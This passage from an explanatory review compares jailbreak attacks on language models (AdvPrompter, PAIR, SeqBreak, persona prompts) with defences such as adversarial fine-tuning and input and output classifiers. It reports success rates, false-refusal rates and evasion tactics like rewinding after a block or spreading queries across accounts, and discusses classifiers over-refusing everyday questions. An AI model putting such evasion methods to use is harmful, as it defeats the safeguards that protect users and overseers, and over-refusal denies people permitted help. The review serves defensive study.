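However, MMLU can't show whether the fine-tuned models refuse too much. All 2,000 examples ended in a refusal, so a model could learn to refuse any request with an odd ending, including harmless ones, and MMLU's plain questions wouldn't reveal that.

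Paulus and colleagues then retrained AdvPrompter against the fine-tuned models, and its single-attempt success rate recovered to roughly a third of the original. By that estimate, about 14% of single attempts would work on Vicuna and 20% on Mistral, and an attacker who can write a new suffix in two seconds would usually try more than one. The fine-tuning made the models harder to attack, but much of the drop to nearly zero came from testing them with a version of AdvPrompter that hadn't been trained against them.

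Paulus and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep alternating between training the attacker and training the target, but they ran only one cycle. Later self-play methods, including the one behind OpenAI's GPT-Red, alternate continuously.

### Why resistance to one attacker may not carry over

Each AdvPrompter prompt is a plainly worded request followed by about 30 tokens that could come from a web page. A model can learn to recognise and refuse this pattern without getting better at spotting a harmful request inside a PAIR role-play, which may never state the request plainly. Paulus and colleagues didn't test the fine-tuned models against PAIR, GCG or any other attack, so their experiment doesn't show how far the resistance extends.

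Tests on commercial models give some evidence that learning to refuse one kind of disguise may give a model little protection against others. DAN prompts hardly ever work on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 any more, and Luo and Han found the same for two other well-known personas. Both models had evidently learned to refuse personas, but SeqBreak, an attack that disguises the request inside a structured format, worked on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% of those to Claude Sonnet 4. SeqBreak had 36 queries per request and the personas had five, but the extra attempts explain little of the gap, because sending the plain request 36 times succeeded only 8% of the time on GPT-4o and 6% on Claude Sonnet 4.

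Teaching a model why it should refuse can help it resist a wider range of attacks. OpenAI calls this kind of training deliberative alignment. The model learns the text of its developer's rules and practises checking in its chain of thought whether a request breaks one. A rule about weapons applies whether the request is for a story, a translation or code, so this training should depend less on the wording of past attacks.

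The experiments already described give only weak evidence that reasoning helps a model resist attacks. The reasoning model o4-mini resisted them better than GPT-4o in Hagendorff and colleagues' test, but the two models differ in many other ways. Reasoning also lengthens every reply, and attackers who can see it can use it, as AutoRAN was designed to do.

### Classifiers before and after the model

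A developer can also use a second model to check prompts and replies without changing the target model. An input classifier screens the prompt before it reaches the target model, and an output classifier screens the prompt and reply together before the user sees the reply. Fluency gives an attacker no special advantage here, because both classifiers look for harmful content. Detection is easier for the output classifier in one respect, because the reply must contain the harmful information to be useful, even if the jailbreak hides the request well.

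Luo and Han compared 15 defences that work without retraining the target, alone and in combination. They measured protection as the average percentage by which a defence lowered the success rates of five strong attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. To measure the effect on ordinary users, they had a language model compare the target's answers to harmless instructions with a reference model's, and recorded how much each defence changed the target's win rate. The table shows a selection.

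| Defence | What it checks or changes | Size of added models | Fall in attack success | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Prompt | 7B | 19% | −8.9% |
| PromptGuard | Prompt | 0.09B | 54% | −0.8% |
| WildGuard | Prompt | 7B | 80% | −9.6% |
| RPO, an optimised safety text | Adds text to the prompt | None | 2% | −16.3% |
| Llama Guard | Reply | 8B | 67% | −4.1% |
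| WildGuard | Reply | 7B | 71% | −6.8% |
| GuardReasoner | Reply | 8B | 67% | −8.3% |
| PromptGuard and WildGuard | Prompt | 7.1B | 87% | −9.6% |
| Two classifiers at each end | Prompt and reply | 35.1B | 95% | −7.8% |
| Two on the prompt, a prompt modification, three on the reply | All of these | 43.1B | 97% | −9.2% |

The perplexity filter seems a poor choice because it lowered answer quality nearly as much as WildGuard did but gave only a quarter of the protection. WildGuard did less harm to ordinary answers when it checked replies than when it checked prompts, probably because some suspicious-looking prompts get harmless replies.

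GuardReasoner, a classifier that reasons before it decides, did no better than Llama Guard and reduced answer quality more. Reasoning about rules therefore doesn't necessarily improve a classifier, at least a small one.

Combining classifiers helped because each one missed different attacks. On an H100 graphics processor, the four-classifier arrangement added about half a second to an average reply from Llama-3-8B, and the largest arrangement added 2.2 seconds. PromptGuard with WildGuard added no measurable delay. For a small operator, memory is a bigger obstacle than the delay, because protecting a model with 8 billion parameters would take classifiers with 35 billion in total.

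### Newer targets and false refusals

Luo and Han then tested their three recommended combinations on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with 200 HarmBench requests. They measured false refusals with 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. Neither model refused any of these harmless prompts without the added defences.

| Combination | GPT-5.4-mini: fall in attack success | GPT-5.4-mini: false refusals | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: fall in attack success | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: false refusals |
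|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard and WildGuard | 90.4% | 1.2% | 84.8% | 1.2% |
| Two classifiers at each end | 92.3% | 8.0% | 96.1% | 7.2% |
| Largest combination | 100.0% | 7.6% | 96.3% | 8.0% |

The 8% false refusal rate amounts to 20 of the 250 prompts. Luo and Han describe the refused prompts as extreme cases, such as a question about a fictional character's credit card details. They also report that answer quality on ordinary instructions barely fell with the largest combination.

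The lightest combination, by contrast, refused only three of the borderline prompts but lowered answer quality on ordinary instructions by 6% on GPT-5.4-mini and 10% on Gemini. A provider that tested only refusals or only answer quality would pick the wrong combination for some of its users.

These results are only indirect evidence about PAIR and similar attacks. Just one of the five attacks, ReNeLLM, uses a language model to write its prompts. Luo and Han also chose the attacks for their strength against undefended models, and acknowledge that this selection may miss attacks aimed at a particular defence.

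Mia and colleagues tested defences on Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that protection varied greatly with the model and the attack. The defences could also substantially increase false refusals and delay, and lower answer quality. When a model works as an agent, they add, an output classifier may block the final reply only after the agent has made an unsafe plan, stored harmful material in its memory or used a tool in a way its rules forbid.

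Attackers who adapt to a defence can do far better than such tests suggest. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Anthropic's tests of Fable 5

Commercial services combine several of these defences. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, with extra safeguards on Fable 5. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's classifiers detect hacking-related requests and route them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks overall.

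This kind of block withholds the newer model's abilities but doesn't guarantee a refusal, because Opus 4.8 may still answer the request. Testers would report different success rates for the same service depending on whether they count every answered request as a jailbreak or only answers from Fable 5.

SC Media reports the results of two Anthropic tests with the classifiers on. In one, the safeguards blocked every offensive hacking task when nobody tried to evade them. In the other, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns per task and could "rewind" the conversation after a block and try something else as if the block had never happened. It succeeded on 5.4% of tasks with Fable 5, compared with 56.6% for Opus 4.8.

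Four hundred turns give an attack many chances to succeed. If every turn had the same independent chance of success, 5.4% would correspond to about one success in 7,200 turns, and 56.6% to about one in 480. Real turns aren't independent, so these are only rough estimates. Most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server, and Anthropic said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones.

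Within weeks, however, a jailbreak of Fable 5 had prompted US export controls. Anthropic then returned the model to general release with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. This is a strong result against a known technique, but it is much weaker evidence of protection against techniques the defender had not yet seen. The same limit applies to the results for models trained to refuse AdvPrompter's prompts.

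A wider safety margin makes classifiers flag more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the biology classifiers had been switching users to a weaker model over everyday questions, such as ones about lab results or symptoms. An update in August reduced these switches by about 85%. In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's classifiers would still block some harmless or borderline requests, because the model was better at hacking and the company wanted a safety margin. These classifiers raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch.

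Anthropic also said that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The term comes from a system for grading jailbreaks that Anthropic published as an early draft when it redeployed Fable 5. Grading by severity helps a company decide how urgently to respond, because one method that reliably unlocks a dangerous subject matters more than a hundred isolated lapses. But it can't replace a success rate, and finding no evidence of a critical jailbreak means little unless we know how hard people looked for one.

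### Outside tests, measured in attempts and in hours

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports automated attacks by outsiders on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The testers made hundreds of thousands of attempts with four families of attack, at least a couple of dozen per request. Three judge models then re-examined every apparent success and decided by majority vote, which should remove many of the false alarms that so many attempts produce. Both models resisted most attacks, but more successes remained than the overall averages suggested.

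Government testers tend to measure the effort needed to jailbreak a model in time. AISI's red team looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. Computer Weekly, citing the institute's first trends report (December 2025), reported that the time the team needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. Every system the institute tested still had some weakness.

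In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies gives a similar example of two models released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes to jailbreak and the second took 7 hours. Davies attributes the increase to engineering investment rather than greater intelligence, because scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance between models. Panfilov and colleagues had found a clearer relationship between capability and resistance, but most of the models they compared had no added classifiers.

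Hours of expert work are harder to compare than success rates because they depend on who does the work and what that person already knows. But they capture the one-time effort of finding a universal jailbreak, which a fixed query budget misses. An attacker can reuse such a jailbreak once it is found, so a company that raises the time needed from minutes to hours deters casual users but only delays determined ones. FAR.AI's July 2026 test of models from OpenAI, Google and others measured that effort in dollars instead of hours.

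### A bare model and a full service

Academic tests mostly send prompts to a model and judge its responses. Tests of a full service also include the provider's safeguards around the model, which may be classifiers, a weaker fallback model, and account monitoring. The two kinds of test can give very different results for the same model, and both can be accurate.

Testing a model without added filters or classifiers shows whether its training alone makes it refuse harmful requests. This matters most when the model has no other protection, as with GPT-OSS-120B or Llama, which anyone can download and run without a classifier. It also matters for subjects that the provider's classifiers don't cover. The extra classifiers on Fable 5 target areas such as hacking and biology, so its response to a request for a defamatory article would depend mainly on its training. Most AdvBench requests concern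 less specialised harms than the ones those classifiers target, so a success rate on AdvBench is a poor guide to how well a company protects against attacks with serious consequences.

A test of the full service shows what a customer could obtain, but it may still overstate how well an attack would work in practice. PAIR sends many openly suspicious queries for each success, which could trigger the stricter filters that some providers apply to repeat offenders. An account that sent PAIR's prompts in bulk could face stricter filtering by the fiftieth request than at the first, while a tester who had the provider's permission or could rewind to an earlier state would not. This kind of monitoring is less effective against attacks that need few queries. AdvPrompter sends one query per attempt after training, and the attacker can train it on an open model, where no provider is watching.

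Monitoring has limits too. An attacker can spread queries over several accounts, and a provider can't suspend someone who found the prompt on an open model and sends it only once. For these attackers, the most relevant figure would be the success rate of a single transferred prompt against the full service, which the published tests of PAIR, AutoDAN and AdvPrompter on current models don't include.
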